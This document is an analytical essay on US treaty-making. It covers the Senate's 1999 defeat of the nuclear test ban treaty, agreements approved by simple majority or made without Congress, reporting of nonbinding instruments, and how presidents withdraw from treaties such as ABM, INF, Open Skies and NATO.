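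Clinton had won votes for the Chemical Weapons Convention by accepting conditions, but in 1999 supporters had only one amendment to offer. It could in principle have contained a long list of conditions, but someone would first have had to negotiate them with doubtful Republicans, and there was almost no time for that. Daschle used the amendment for six "safeguards" that Clinton had announced in August 1995. They committed the government to:

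- fund a programme for maintaining the weapons without tests
- keep the laboratories modern
- preserve the ability to resume testing
- improve treaty monitoring
- improve intelligence on other countries' weapons
- consider leaving the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for an important type of weapon

The Senate adopted the amendment. But sceptics had known about these promises for four years, so it gave them nothing new.

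More time for bargaining would not have answered every objection. Owens (1999) points out in *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* that the treaty did not allow reservations to its terms. Senators could have demanded more money for the laboratories in exchange for their votes, but they could not have given the treaty an end date or permitted very small tests.

### Could the weapons be trusted without tests?

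The Department of Energy had set up a $4.5 billion-a-year "stockpile stewardship" programme to maintain the weapons without nuclear tests. It combined inspections of existing warheads with computer simulation and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Schlesinger told senators that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline without testing and that the programme would not be fully working for another ten years. Lott argued that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that in three-quarters of those cases only testing had revealed the problem.

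Kimball answered with a 1996 study by the three weapons laboratories, in which nuclear tests had revealed fewer than 1% of about 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. Since 1970 only one test in 387 had detected a flaw caused by ageing. Lott counted designs that had ever needed a test, while Kimball counted all recorded defects. Kimball's figures are more relevant to ageing weapons, because nearly all the defects that tests revealed were in older types that had since left the stockpile. They do not show whether engineers could trust every future repair without a test. The physicist Richard Garwin responded to that worry by saying that the laboratories could remanufacture parts to the original, tested specifications as often as necessary.

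The directors of the three laboratories testified on 7 October, and both sides then quoted them. Robinson, who ran Sandia National Laboratories and had earlier led American negotiations with Moscow on nuclear testing, was the most sceptical in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* (1999). He said that no one could guarantee that stewardship would succeed, or even that its success could be proved. The directors had called it the best way to maintain the weapons without testing, but Robinson noted that this was close to a tautology, because they had been told to consider only the case of no testing.

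When the Democratic senator Carl Levin questioned them, the directors said they supported the treaty if Congress fully funded the programme and adopted the six safeguards. The next day they said in a joint statement that they were "confident" the programme could maintain the deterrent without nuclear testing, although there could never be a guarantee. Kimball suggests that the laboratories had a financial motive to stress the difficulty of the work. Robinson said the testimony was independent and that no one had vetted it.

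The directors' position was more consistent than the quotations in the debate suggested. They thought the programme would probably work but could not say how large the risk of failure was. Robinson said that whether to accept this risk in return for a worldwide ban was a policy question. Many senators wanted the scientists to answer it for them, and opponents could treat anything less than a guarantee as a reason to vote no.

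### Could anyone detect cheating?

Opponents said that no one could verify a ban on explosions of every size, and Robinson agreed. Richard Lugar told the Senate it was commonly understood that the United States could not detect explosions below a few kilotons, and that a country could muffle a test by conducting it in a large underground cavity. Robinson warned that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it obeyed the ban while others tested just below the limit of detection.

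The administration conceded that some small tests might escape notice but said they would not matter militarily. William Cohen, the secretary of defense, was confident that the United States could detect any level of testing that could undermine its deterrent. Kimball argued that a test below a few hundred tons could not adequately show whether a two-stage thermonuclear weapon worked. Robinson thought that tests below a kiloton could still be useful for some designs. They disagreed mainly about how useful a small test would be to a country that already had nuclear weapons.

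Supporters also replied that other countries could conduct small tests whether or not the treaty existed, and that the treaty would add several hundred monitoring sites to what American intelligence already had. This is a good answer to the claim that the treaty would make cheating harder to detect, but it does not fully address Robinson's worry that the United States would give up tests that other countries continued.

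### Permanence and proliferation

The treaty allows a member to withdraw if its "supreme national interests" are at stake. In a letter that Helms read into the record on the day of the vote, Henry Kissinger called this option "more theoretical than practical". He thought governments were reluctant to leave even a two-party treaty and would be more reluctant to leave a permanent one with many members.

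Many opponents did not want to resume testing. International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999) reports that Republicans who had voted against the treaty still supported the existing moratorium. They objected to the treaty because it was a permanent legal promise, whereas a president could end the moratorium at any time.

American negotiators at first wanted a special right to leave the test ban after ten years, but they failed to get it. Thomas Graham, a former arms control ambassador, said at the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment* press conference that states without nuclear weapons replied that they would accept a ten-year test ban if the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which they had given up such weapons, also lasted only ten years. Making that treaty permanent mattered far more to Washington than an exit from the test ban.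 In Putnam's terms, the agreements acceptable to other governments and those acceptable to two-thirds of the Senate may not have overlapped.

The two sides also disagreed about whether a test ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Supporters argued that a country could not be confident in an advanced weapon it had never tested. They added that in 1995 the nuclear powers had promised a test ban to help win the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so rejecting the ban would weaken that treaty too. Opponents replied that South Africa had built bombs without testing them, and that countries such as India and Pakistan cared more about local rivalries than about American restraint.

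Robinson's testimony partly supported both arguments. He thought a test ban could not stop a determined government from building a few basic weapons, but he doubted that any country could develop "a potent and diverse nuclear arsenal" without tests. The treaty was therefore more likely to limit the growth of new arsenals than to prevent countries from building them.

### Lugar's vote

Lugar had worked for Senate approval of five major arms control agreements, including both START treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention. His opposition hurt the test ban treaty more than that of Helms, who was expected to vote no. In Lugar (1999), *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT*, issued on 7 October, he called the stewardship programme unproven and the treaty's verification ineffective. He contrasted the test ban with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection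 proceeds unless the council votes to stop it. Under the test ban, the United States would need 29 other votes before an inspection could proceed.

Lugar also thought the treaty had no real means of punishing a violator. He argued that a country testing its first weapon would already have violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a second prohibition would add little. That argument does not apply to India and Pakistan, which had never joined that treaty. Lugar's broader concern was that a treaty people came to see as ineffective would weaken support for arms control that worked.

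In the same statement, Lugar regretted that the Senate was taking up the treaty in "an abrupt and truncated manner". He said that many senators knew little about it and that presidential leadership had been almost entirely absent. A commentary printed in the Congressional Record for 12 October called his opposition the treaty's "kiss-of-death", because supporters could not plausibly reach a two-thirds majority without him.

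### Why the Senate did not postpone the vote

By 5 October leading senators of both parties knew that the treaty would fail, and Lott and Daschle began to discuss a delay. Lott would agree only if Clinton asked for the delay and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton made the request in writing on 11 October but refused to make the promise.

According to International Information Programs, Clinton's spokesman, Joe Lockhart, said the White House would not promise to keep the treaty shelved no matter what happened in the world. Kimball adds that such a promise might have weakened the legal basis for the country's duty, as a signatory, not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

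The same duty gave opponents a reason to insist on a vote. Helms told the Senate that unless it explicitly rejected the treaty, international law would continue to bind the United States to it. Daschle replied that only the president could end a signatory's obligations, by making clear that the country did not intend to join. On this view, rejection by the Senate would not release the United States, so there was no legal need to hurry.

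On 12 October, 62 senators, including 24 Republicans, signed a letter asking for a delay until the next Congress. John Warner, a Republican who opposed the treaty, had organized the letter with the Democrat Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Daschle also offered to leave the treaty alone until 2001 unless there were "extraordinary circumstances", which he and Lott would define together. The two leaders nearly agreed on these terms.

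But the Senate could change a unanimous consent agreement only by unanimous consent. Helms, Kyl, James Inhofe, Paul Coverdell and Bob Smith went to Lott's office and said they would block any delay. Smith had told the Senate that postponement would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty, and that there was "no conservative victory in that". The five also had reason to think Daschle might use his exception. Pakistan's army overthrew the elected government that same day, and the next day Daschle suggested that this might already be an extraordinary circumstance.

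The Democrats had one procedural chance left to prevent a vote on the treaty. The Senate had interrupted its debate to deal with an agricultural spending bill, and Lott needed a simple majority to return to the treaty. If the 45 Democrats and five Republicans had voted against his motion, it would have failed on a tie, and the treaty would have stayed on the calendar. Finding five Republicans seemed feasible, because 24 had just asked for a delay.

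The motion passed 55 to 45 on a party-line vote. All 55 Republicans supported it, including the four who voted for the treaty later that day. According to the Arms Control Association's report, Lott had not approved of the four voting against the motion, which made it a test of party loyalty. Lott himself was cautious because conservatives had attacked him for voting for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and he had told Democrats that he would not expose himself to that again.

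In the final vote that evening, the treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Forty-four Democrats voted for it, along with the Republicans John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith and Arlen Specter. Robert Byrd, a Democrat who believed that the Senate had failed in its duty to consider the treaty properly, voted "present".

### Competing explanations for the defeat

At a news conference the next day, recorded in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *The President's News Conference* (1999), Clinton blamed "partisan politics of the worst kind". The best evidence for this is the procedural vote, in which all two dozen Republicans who believed that a vote on the treaty would be a mistake voted to hold it. John Isaacs, a lobbyist for the treaty, said at the press conference with Graham that Republicans distrusted Clinton so deeply that they were willing to damage national security to damage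 him. That would explain why they followed Lott, but not why Lugar and others who had voted for Clinton's chemical weapons treaty at his request opposed this one.

Lott maintained that the vote was entirely about the treaty's substance. John Bolton, a former State Department official, agreed in the Taipei Times and described the defeat as the separation of powers working properly. Opponents had serious arguments, which the most respected Republicans on arms control found persuasive. But before the hearings began, Kyl already had pledges from enough senators to defeat the treaty. Those senators may have known the main arguments, since Washington had debated test bans for forty years. Even so, their leaders chose a procedure that made it very hard for anyone to change their mind.

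Observers on both sides of the treaty debate, including Kimball, Lugar, Owens and Bolton, criticized Clinton for doing too little for the treaty before October 1999. Poor preparation is therefore the best supported of the explanations, though it is less clear that a better campaign would have succeeded. Graham thought that several months of hearings might have given the treaty a chance. Isaacs thought that six weeks might have been enough, but admitted that they would have made no difference if Republicans were determined to unite against the treaty.

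Six weeks would probably have been too few. If every Democrat and all 13 Republicans whom Kyl had not signed up had voted for the treaty, it would have had 58 votes, and Clinton would still have had to persuade nine senators to break their pledges. He would have had a much better chance before Kyl began collecting pledges in the spring.

The short schedule also made doubts about the treaty harder to resolve. Because the treaty permanently banned tests of any size, senators had to be confident about the condition of American weapons decades later. Long hearings and conditions they had helped write might have given them some of that confidence. With less than two weeks, an unsure senator had good reason to vote no, because the Senate could approve the treaty later but could not easily undo a ratification.

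The treaty did not win even a simple majority, so the two-thirds rule alone does not explain its defeat. But the rule probably affected how many senators voted for it. Kyl needed only 34 votes to guarantee its defeat. Once he had them, a moderate Republican who voted for the treaty would have angered the party's leaders without saving it. If a simple majority had been enough, Kyl's 42 pledges would not have guaranteed a defeat, and Lott would have taken a much greater risk by calling the vote.

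## Agreements made without a two-thirds vote

Presidents submit only a small share of their international agreements to the two-thirds Senate vote that defeated the test ban treaty. The Constitution provides no other way for a president to make an agreement with a foreign country, but Congress began authorizing other ways almost immediately. In 1790 it allowed the president to borrow abroad to pay off Revolutionary War debts, and in 1792 it let the Postmaster General arrange to exchange mail with foreign post offices.

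In its first half-century, the United States joined sixty treaties and a smaller number of executive agreements, according to Chan Robles' *International Agreements Without Senate Approval*. In the half-century after 1939, more than 90 percent of its new international agreements were executive agreements. Hathaway traces the change to trade. As the United States moved away from protectionism in the twentieth century, Congress authorized presidents to negotiate reciprocal tariff cuts, and the same legal device then spread to almost every other subject.

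### The numbers

For the years 1980 to 2000, Hathaway counted 375 treaties, about 12% of the total, and 2,744 executive agreements that did not obviously rest on the president's authority alone. The number of executive agreements is uncertain because they rarely state their legal basis. Hathaway and a research assistant searched the statute books for laws authorizing them and found some for each of the twenty most common subjects, which account for 1,962 agreements. They did not identify authorizing laws for the other 782, which cover 93 less common subjects.

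| Subject, 1980–2000 | Treaties | Congressional-executive agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | 0 | 358 |
| Trade and commerce | 27 | 226 |
| Debt | 0 | 220 |
| Post | 0 | 204 |
| Investment | 43 | 77 |
| Fisheries, shipping and other maritime matters | 53 | 68 |
| Education | 1 | 67 |
| Extradition and criminal assistance | 103 | 28 (none on extradition) |
| Taxation | 73 | 0 |
| Arms control | 15 | 0 |
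| Human rights | 5 | 0 |

These totals give every agreement the same weight. The 2,744 executive agreements include 45 about the Peace Corps and 43 about mapping, while the 15 arms control treaties include both START treaties. But presidents have also made important commitments without a two-thirds vote. Congress approved American membership of the World Trade Organization and the Bretton Woods financial institutions by simple majority. Hathaway found more executive agreements (152) than treaties (130) even among agreements with many parties, for which treaties are supposed to be best suited.

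Between October 2023 and March 2025, the latest period for which figures are available, the State Department reported 311 agreements and nonbinding instruments, according to *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, notes that 88 of them were nonbinding, which leaves 223 binding agreements.

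### What each form rests on

The State Department normally decides which form an agreement will take, under the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 memorandum. Officials consider eight factors, such as how far the agreement commits the whole nation, whether it will affect state laws, and how quickly the parties need it. Hathaway argues that only two of them, what Congress prefers and how the United States has handled similar agreements before, help much in choosing between a treaty and a congressional-executive agreement. Extradition agreements, for example, go to the Senate largely because earlier ones did.

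Most congressional-executive agreements rest on a law that Congress passed before the negotiations, sometimes decades before. The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, for example, authorizes large numbers of agreements on debt, defence and narcotics. Congress does not vote on the results, so its role in any one agreement can be very small. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department also sometimes cites statutes that do not expressly authorize agreements. To justify paying Canada for flood control on the Columbia River, it cited an existing treaty and a law that appropriated the money.

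Congress can keep more control by requiring the president to submit the finished text. Under a 1976 law, a fisheries agreement takes effect sixty days after the president submits it unless Congress passes a joint resolution rejecting it. Congress can also require a vote to approve an agreement before it takes effect, but Hathaway found only a few cases of this in two decades.

The United States, Canada and Mexico signed the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in December 1992. Congress approved it the next year by simple majorities, 234 to 200 in the House and 61 to 38 in the Senate, under "fast track", a procedure dating from 1974 that guarantees a trade agreement a vote and bars amendments. The UN disability convention received the same Senate vote in 2012 but failed because, as a treaty, it needed two-thirds.

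When Congress approves an agreement by statute, the agreement has the force of federal law and can change tariffs without further legislation. The president has to win over the House as well as the Senate.

The Supreme Court upheld an executive agreement about crimes by American troops in Japan. The agreement was based on an earlier treaty, and the Court upheld it partly because the Senate knew the agreement was planned when it approved that treaty.

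Presidents have based some sole executive agreements, including the one that stopped the fighting with Spain in 1898, on their command of the armed forces. The Supreme Court has upheld others that settle claims against foreign governments, but it has said little about how far the president's power to act alone goes. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the State Department has recently justified several agreements solely by the president's power over the "conduct of foreign relations", a phrase that Article II of the Constitution does not contain. They include the agreements establishing the Board of Peace and an investment fund with Ukraine. If a sole executive agreement conflicts with a statute, American courts generally follow the statute.

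### SALT I: an arms agreement by simple majority

The Interim Agreement of 1972, part of the SALT I accords with the Soviet Union, is the main example of a nuclear arms limit that Congress approved by majority vote. President Nixon signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together with the ABM Treaty on missile defence. The five-year agreement barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles and from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. It also limited their missile submarines.

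In a letter to Nixon that June, the State Department (1972) recommended sending the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses. It described the Interim Agreement as "limited in scope and time", a measure to hold numbers down while the two governments negotiated a fuller treaty. Fear of the two-thirds rule probably does not explain the choice to handle the Interim Agreement differently, since the Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 to 2 on 3 August, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*.

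The House approved the Interim Agreement on 18 August by 330 to 7, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*. In the Senate, Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, objected that the freeze left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers. Administration officials answered that the United States was ahead in bombers, multiple warheads and technology overall. An article in the Congressional Record (1972) quotes Jackson's reply that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers."

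Jackson proposed an amendment urging the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. The Senate adopted it by 56 to 35 on 14 September, according to Voteview. The House accepted the Senate's version by 308 to 4, and Nixon signed the joint resolution on 30 September. The agreement entered into force three days later, a little over four months after the Moscow signing.

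Nixon had to bargain with sceptics much as he would have over a treaty. In *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement* (Nixon, 1972), he praised the bipartisan support for what he called an executive agreement. Because almost nobody in Congress opposed the agreement outright, the precedent does not show whether a president could use a majority vote to pass an arms limit that a third of the Senate was determined to stop.

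### The statute on arms limits

Section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the U.S. Code also restricts a president who wants to limit American weapons. It forbids any action under an act of Congress that would commit the country to cutting or capping its forces or weapons "in a militarily significant manner", unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress authorizes the action through "further affirmative legislation". The original 1961 provision covered any obligation to disarm or to limit forces. Congress added the words about military significance in 1994, so minor limits no longer need its approval.

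Administrations have read the section as allowing either a treaty or a statute. A State Department lawyer wrote in 1988 that neither the 1961 act nor the Constitution dictated which one a president should use, although the department had sent nearly every significant arms agreement to the Senate. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) went further, concluding that Congress could authorize an executive agreement that substantially changed an existing arms control treaty. Congress was then considering a bill to require a new treaty for any substantive change to the ABM Treaty.

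The Justice Department reasoned partly from Congress's powers over war. Congress can declare war, which may end a treaty, and it can make peace by statute, as it did in 1921 after the Senate had refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles. The department argued that if Congress can end a war, it can authorize agreements that make war less likely. Its lawyers worked for a president who stood to gain from being able to choose how an agreement was approved. The House's own lawyers had reached a similar conclusion about arms agreements in 1985, but that conclusion would give the House a vote on them.

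The wording of section 2573(b) leaves a president some room to act alone. It applies to actions that "obligate" the country, so a nonbinding promise to limit weapons appears to fall outside it. It also covers only action under "this chapter or any other Act", and a president might argue that this excludes an agreement based purely on constitutional powers. Informal limits have some precedent, since from 1963 to 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union kept nuclear weapons out of orbit under an unwritten understanding that the Senate never approved.

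### Can a majority vote replace the treaty?

Lawyers have argued since the 1940s over whether Congress may approve by simple majority any international agreement the Senate could approve by two-thirds. Myres McDougal and Asher Lans maintained in 1945 that the two methods were completely interchangeable, while Edwin Borchard replied that the Constitution required a treaty for some agreements. That year, a constitutional amendment to replace the two-thirds rule with a majority vote in both houses failed. According to Hathaway, one reason was that many in Congress thought they could get the same result without amending the Constitution.

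NAFTA revived the dispute. In *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* (1995), Bruce Ackerman and David Golove conceded that the framers did not intend the methods to be interchangeable. They argued that the president, Congress, the courts and legal scholars together created a new constitutional understanding in the late 1930s and 1940s, which Congress put into practice when it approved the Bretton Woods agreement in 1945.

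Laurence Tribe answered that a change of practice cannot amend the Constitution. The Treaty Clause does not describe treaties as the "only" way to make international agreements, but Tribe thought this omission did not permit avoiding the two-thirds vote. On this view, NAFTA, the World Trade Organization and Bretton Woods should have gone to the Senate as treaties. Tribe also argued that if congressional-executive agreements could always replace treaties, Congress could exceed its listed powers.

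John Yoo proposed a compromise in 2001. He argued that both houses must approve agreements on matters over which Congress has express powers, such as foreign trade, so that the same people make the rules whether or not a foreign country is involved. Treaties would still be required for subjects beyond Congress's powers and for those where its powers overlap with the president's. Yoo claimed that American practice matched this division almost perfectly.

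Hathaway's figures count against both Yoo and the advocates of interchangeability. Investment agreements took both forms in large numbers, which does not fit Yoo's separate spheres. But extradition and human rights agreements never used the majority route, which would be strange if the two forms were fully interchangeable. Hathaway attributes the pattern to history. In the 1950s, for example, senators who feared that human rights agreements would undermine racial segregation supported a constitutional amendment, named after Senator John Bricker, to restrict treaties. The amendment failed, but afterwards human rights agreements went only to the Senate, as treaties that American courts could barely enforce.

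Hathaway's proposal for majority approval covers only agreements that Congress votes on after they are finished. She does not consider a general authorization passed years earlier an adequate substitute for a treaty.

Tribe has the stronger argument about the Constitution's text, which contains no hint of a second procedure for important agreements. But Congress, presidents and courts have accepted that procedure for so long that a successful legal challenge to a trade agreement is very unlikely. Its use for arms control is less settled. Even Louis Henkin, who regarded the two methods as generally interchangeable, thought doubts might arise over a major alliance or disarmament agreement.

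The majority route also offers less political advantage than it appears to, because opponents can filibuster the approving law unless a special procedure such as fast track applies. Supporters therefore usually need 60 senators as well as a majority of the House. The disability convention had at least 60 votes in the Senate, but the test ban treaty had only 48.

### Nonbinding instruments and the duty to report

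A president can avoid these votes by making a nonbinding instrument. In a 2025 submission to the UN's International Law Commission, the United States praised the flexibility of such instruments and their "minimal procedural or other requirements". Hollis, a former State Department treaty lawyer, explains that governments can make them quickly and can usually end them immediately, and that breaking one brings no legal penalty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is probably the best-known example.

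Until recently, presidents did not have to tell Congress about nonbinding instruments. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the secretary of state to send Congress every binding agreement other than a treaty within 60 days of its entry into force. Congress passed it after a Senate subcommittee discovered unreported agreements on military aid and foreign bases. Many reports still arrived late, and Congress cut off money for carrying out late-reported agreements in 1988–89 and 2005–07.

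The law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway showed in a 2020 article that reports were still late and often gave vague legal justifications. In a separate article, they described how the executive branch was making more nonbinding agreements, which the act did not cover. Their work led Congress to amend the act in December 2022, and the changes took effect the following September.

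The State Department must now report monthly on agreements and significant nonbinding instruments, first when officials conclude them and again when they take effect. It must explain the legal authority for each and publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect. A nonbinding instrument counts as significant if it could reasonably have a significant impact on foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to obtain the text of an arrangement with El Salvador for detaining people the United States had deported.

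The amended act exempts nonbinding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Some scholars believe this excludes a considerable number. The 88 nonbinding instruments in the recent reports are therefore a minimum, and many of the missing ones probably concern security.

The GAO's audit of June 2026 found that the State Department had reported 90 of the 311 agreements and instruments late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. The department told Congress about one agreement roughly five months after officials had concluded it. It reported binding agreements late slightly more often than nonbinding instruments, and the gap between the two was much wider for publication.

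| | Binding agreements | Nonbinding instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Reported late to Congress | 30% | 25% |
| Published within 120 days (estimate) | 38% | 78% |
| Published by July 2025 (estimate) | 77% | 100% |

Much of the delay came from waiting for signed copies from abroad, translating documents, and officials' mistakes. The more serious problem is that nobody knows whether the list is complete. The GAO found that the State Department did not ask other agencies to confirm that they had submitted everything, and the department rejected a recommendation to do so. The department also justified every nonbinding instrument with the same general statement about the president's constitutional powers, so Congress learns almost nothing from it about any particular instrument.

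Hollis argues that compliance has worsened since the audit period ended. Lawfare, the national security publication that ran Hollis's article, has sued over unpublished agreements. It alleges that the Trump administration has failed to publish or legally justify agreements on deporting foreign nationals to Latin America, on economic and defence partnerships in the Middle East, and on trade with allies.

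### Does Senate obstruction explain the change?

Critics of the two-thirds rule often say that an obstructive Senate has driven presidents to use other forms of agreement, and in some cases it clearly has. Congress annexed Texas by joint resolution in 1845, after the Senate had rejected a treaty of annexation, and ended the war with Germany by resolution in 1921, after the Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles. Senators have also long suspected presidents of bypassing the Senate. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty Powers Resolution* (1976), the record of a hearing, includes a list of executive agreements "Which Should Have Been Treaties".

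Most executive agreements have a simpler explanation. Hathaway's figures average about 130 a year, while the Senate approved about 26 treaties a year in its busiest recent Congresses. Even a friendly Senate would struggle to examine five times as many. It could approve them in bundles, as it sometimes does with treaties, but there would be little point in seeking two-thirds support for a postal agreement that Congress has already authorized by statute.

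The recent decline in treaties is too small to have had much effect on these totals. Between 2013 and 2018 the Senate approved about 23 fewer treaties a year than in the late 1990s. Even if presidents had replaced every missing treaty with an executive agreement, Hathaway's yearly figure would have risen by less than a fifth. The latest reports list 223 binding agreements, or about 150 a year, which is higher than Hathaway's figure but includes the obvious sole executive agreements that Hathaway left out.

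Subject matter explains less than it might seem to about which agreements go to the Senate. Presidents still send extradition and tax agreements there, although most are routine. Human rights agreements have met some of the strongest opposition in the Senate, yet Hathaway found none that used the majority route. When the Senate blocks one, the United States usually does not join. Obstruction can thus reduce the number of commitments without moving them to the majority route.

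Presidential preference matters most for major agreements that never go to Congress. Presidents could avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both houses to approve an agreement by majority vote, as Nixon did in 1972, but they rarely do so outside trade. A president facing a hostile House has little to gain from asking, and even a friendly Congress may demand changes or take months to act. The Senate's rule gives presidents a reason to avoid treaties, but their use of nonbinding instruments suggests that they often want to avoid any vote.

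## How later presidents undo commitments

A president can leave a treaty that two-thirds of the Senate approved almost as easily as an agreement that Congress never voted on. The Constitution contains a procedure for making treaties but none for ending them, and over the twentieth century presidents came to end them without congressional approval.

International law does little to stop later presidents from undoing commitments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), a head of state can generally withdraw from a treaty if the treaty permits withdrawal and the government follows the procedure it sets. That usually means sending written notice and waiting six months or a year. American law is less clear and varies somewhat with the form of the agreement.

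| Form | Who can end it | How soon | What remains in domestic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty (US sense) | In practice, the president alone | After the treaty's notice period | Any statute Congress passed to carry it out |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Probably the president alone, unless Congress has limited withdrawal | After the agreement's notice period | The approving statute, unless Congress wrote it to lapse |
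| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | After any notice period in the agreement | Usually nothing |
| Nonbinding instrument | The president alone | Immediately | Existing statutes, such as sanctions laws, which the president can apply again |

A president cannot repeal a statute. If the United States left NATO, for example, its NATO-related statutes on military purchasing, export controls and visas would remain law until Congress changed them, though it might be unclear how some of them applied.

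Congress can also undo a commitment in domestic law. When a new statute conflicts with an earlier treaty or congressional-executive agreement, American courts follow the statute. But as Hathaway points out, the United States remains obligated to its partners until the president withdraws from the agreement, so Congress can put the country in breach.

### How presidents came to withdraw alone

In 1798, when war with France seemed possible, Congress passed a law declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States. Whenever Congress has tried to end a treaty since then, it has relied on the president to notify the other side. For most of the nineteenth century the two branches shared the decision, and Congress or the Senate usually authorized or instructed the president to give notice. After Congress called for an end to a treaty with Britain over the Oregon Territory,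 Secretary of State James Buchanan wrote that the president had a duty to comply.

William McKinley departed from earlier practice in 1899 by ending parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on his own. Executive branch officials were still cautious ten years later, when a memorandum described joint action with Congress as the more "effective and unquestionable" method. Withdrawal by the president alone became more common under Franklin Roosevelt and then became the norm.

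Defenders of a president's power to withdraw from treaties without the Senate's consent compare treaties to appointments. The Senate must approve a cabinet secretary, but the president can dismiss one alone. Opponents compare treaties to statutes, because the Constitution makes both the supreme law of the land and a president cannot repeal a statute alone. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1801 that only an act of the legislature could rescind a treaty. Defenders reply that the Supremacy Clause ranks treaties and statutes above state law but does not make them alike in every other way.

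Most specialists now accept that a president may withdraw from a treaty alone if the treaty allows withdrawal and Congress has not forbidden it. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues instead that the Constitution gives presidents no general power to withdraw alone.

The Supreme Court has had one chance to settle the matter, in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Carter had announced that he would end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan as part of establishing relations with the government in Beijing. Congress had passed a law expressing its view that the two branches should consult before any such change, but it had not prohibited such a change. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled for them, but an appeals court ruled for Carter.

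The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices called it a political question, meaning one that the elected branches must resolve between themselves. Justice Lewis Powell supplied the fifth vote on the narrower ground that there was not yet a dispute for judges to decide, because Congress had taken no formal action against the withdrawal. If Congress had acted, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to resolve the dispute.

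Until 2020 the executive branch claimed only that presidents could withdraw from treaties when Congress had not restricted them. That year the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the power to withdraw belongs exclusively to the president and that Congress cannot limit it by law. The office's opinions traditionally bind the executive branch but not the courts.

### Three arms control treaties

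Three withdrawals this century show how little Congress has done to stop presidents from leaving treaties that the Senate approved.

| Treaty | Date of notice | Date of exit | Response in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | December 2001 | June 2002 | A nonbinding resolution condemning the withdrawal failed, and 32 House members lost a lawsuit |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | February 2019 | August 2019 | Congress passed nothing formally opposing the withdrawal |
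| Open Skies Treaty | May 2020 | November 2020 | Congress had already required 120 days' warning, which the administration did not give |

All three treaties had wide support when the Senate considered them. The INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, passed by 93 to 5. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty because it restricted missile defences. Donald Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that violated it.

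Congress came closest to intervening over the Open Skies Treaty, which let member countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The House wanted to deny the Defense Department money for a withdrawal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two chambers compromised in 2019 by requiring the secretaries of defense and state to tell Congress in advance that leaving served national security and that they had consulted the other parties. Brookings' *Congress's control over treaties* explains that the treaty separately required six months' notice to those parties.

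The Trump administration notified the other parties on 22 May 2020 without first giving Congress its 120 days, and the Office of Legal Counsel wrote its opinion on exclusive power to justify this. If the administration had given Congress notice that day and waited, it could not have notified the other parties until September. The withdrawal would then have taken effect in March 2021, and Joe Biden, who became president that January, would have had time to cancel it. Some members of Congress complained, but neither chamber took formal action.

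Judges often look at past practice when they decide disputes between the president and Congress, so each treaty withdrawal that Congress tolerates probably strengthens the next president's case.

### The statute on leaving NATO

In 2023 Congress tried to stop presidents from withdrawing from NATO unilaterally. Section 1250A of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2024 forbids the president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act allowing it. The section also bars spending on an unauthorized withdrawal and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days beforehand. The treaty itself requires a year's notice to the other members. The Congressional Research Service believes this is the first statute to prohibit a president from unilaterally withdrawing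 from a treaty.

The Justice Department has not withdrawn its 2020 opinion, so a president who wanted to leave NATO could call Section 1250A unconstitutional and give notice anyway. A challenger would then have to persuade a court to hear the case. The political question doctrine would be less of an obstacle than it was in *Goldwater*, because Congress has now taken the kind of formal action that Powell found missing. In 2012 the Supreme Court also held that courts could decide a dispute over the State Department's refusal to follow a law on the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem, reasoning that judges ordinarily decide whether statutes are constitutional.

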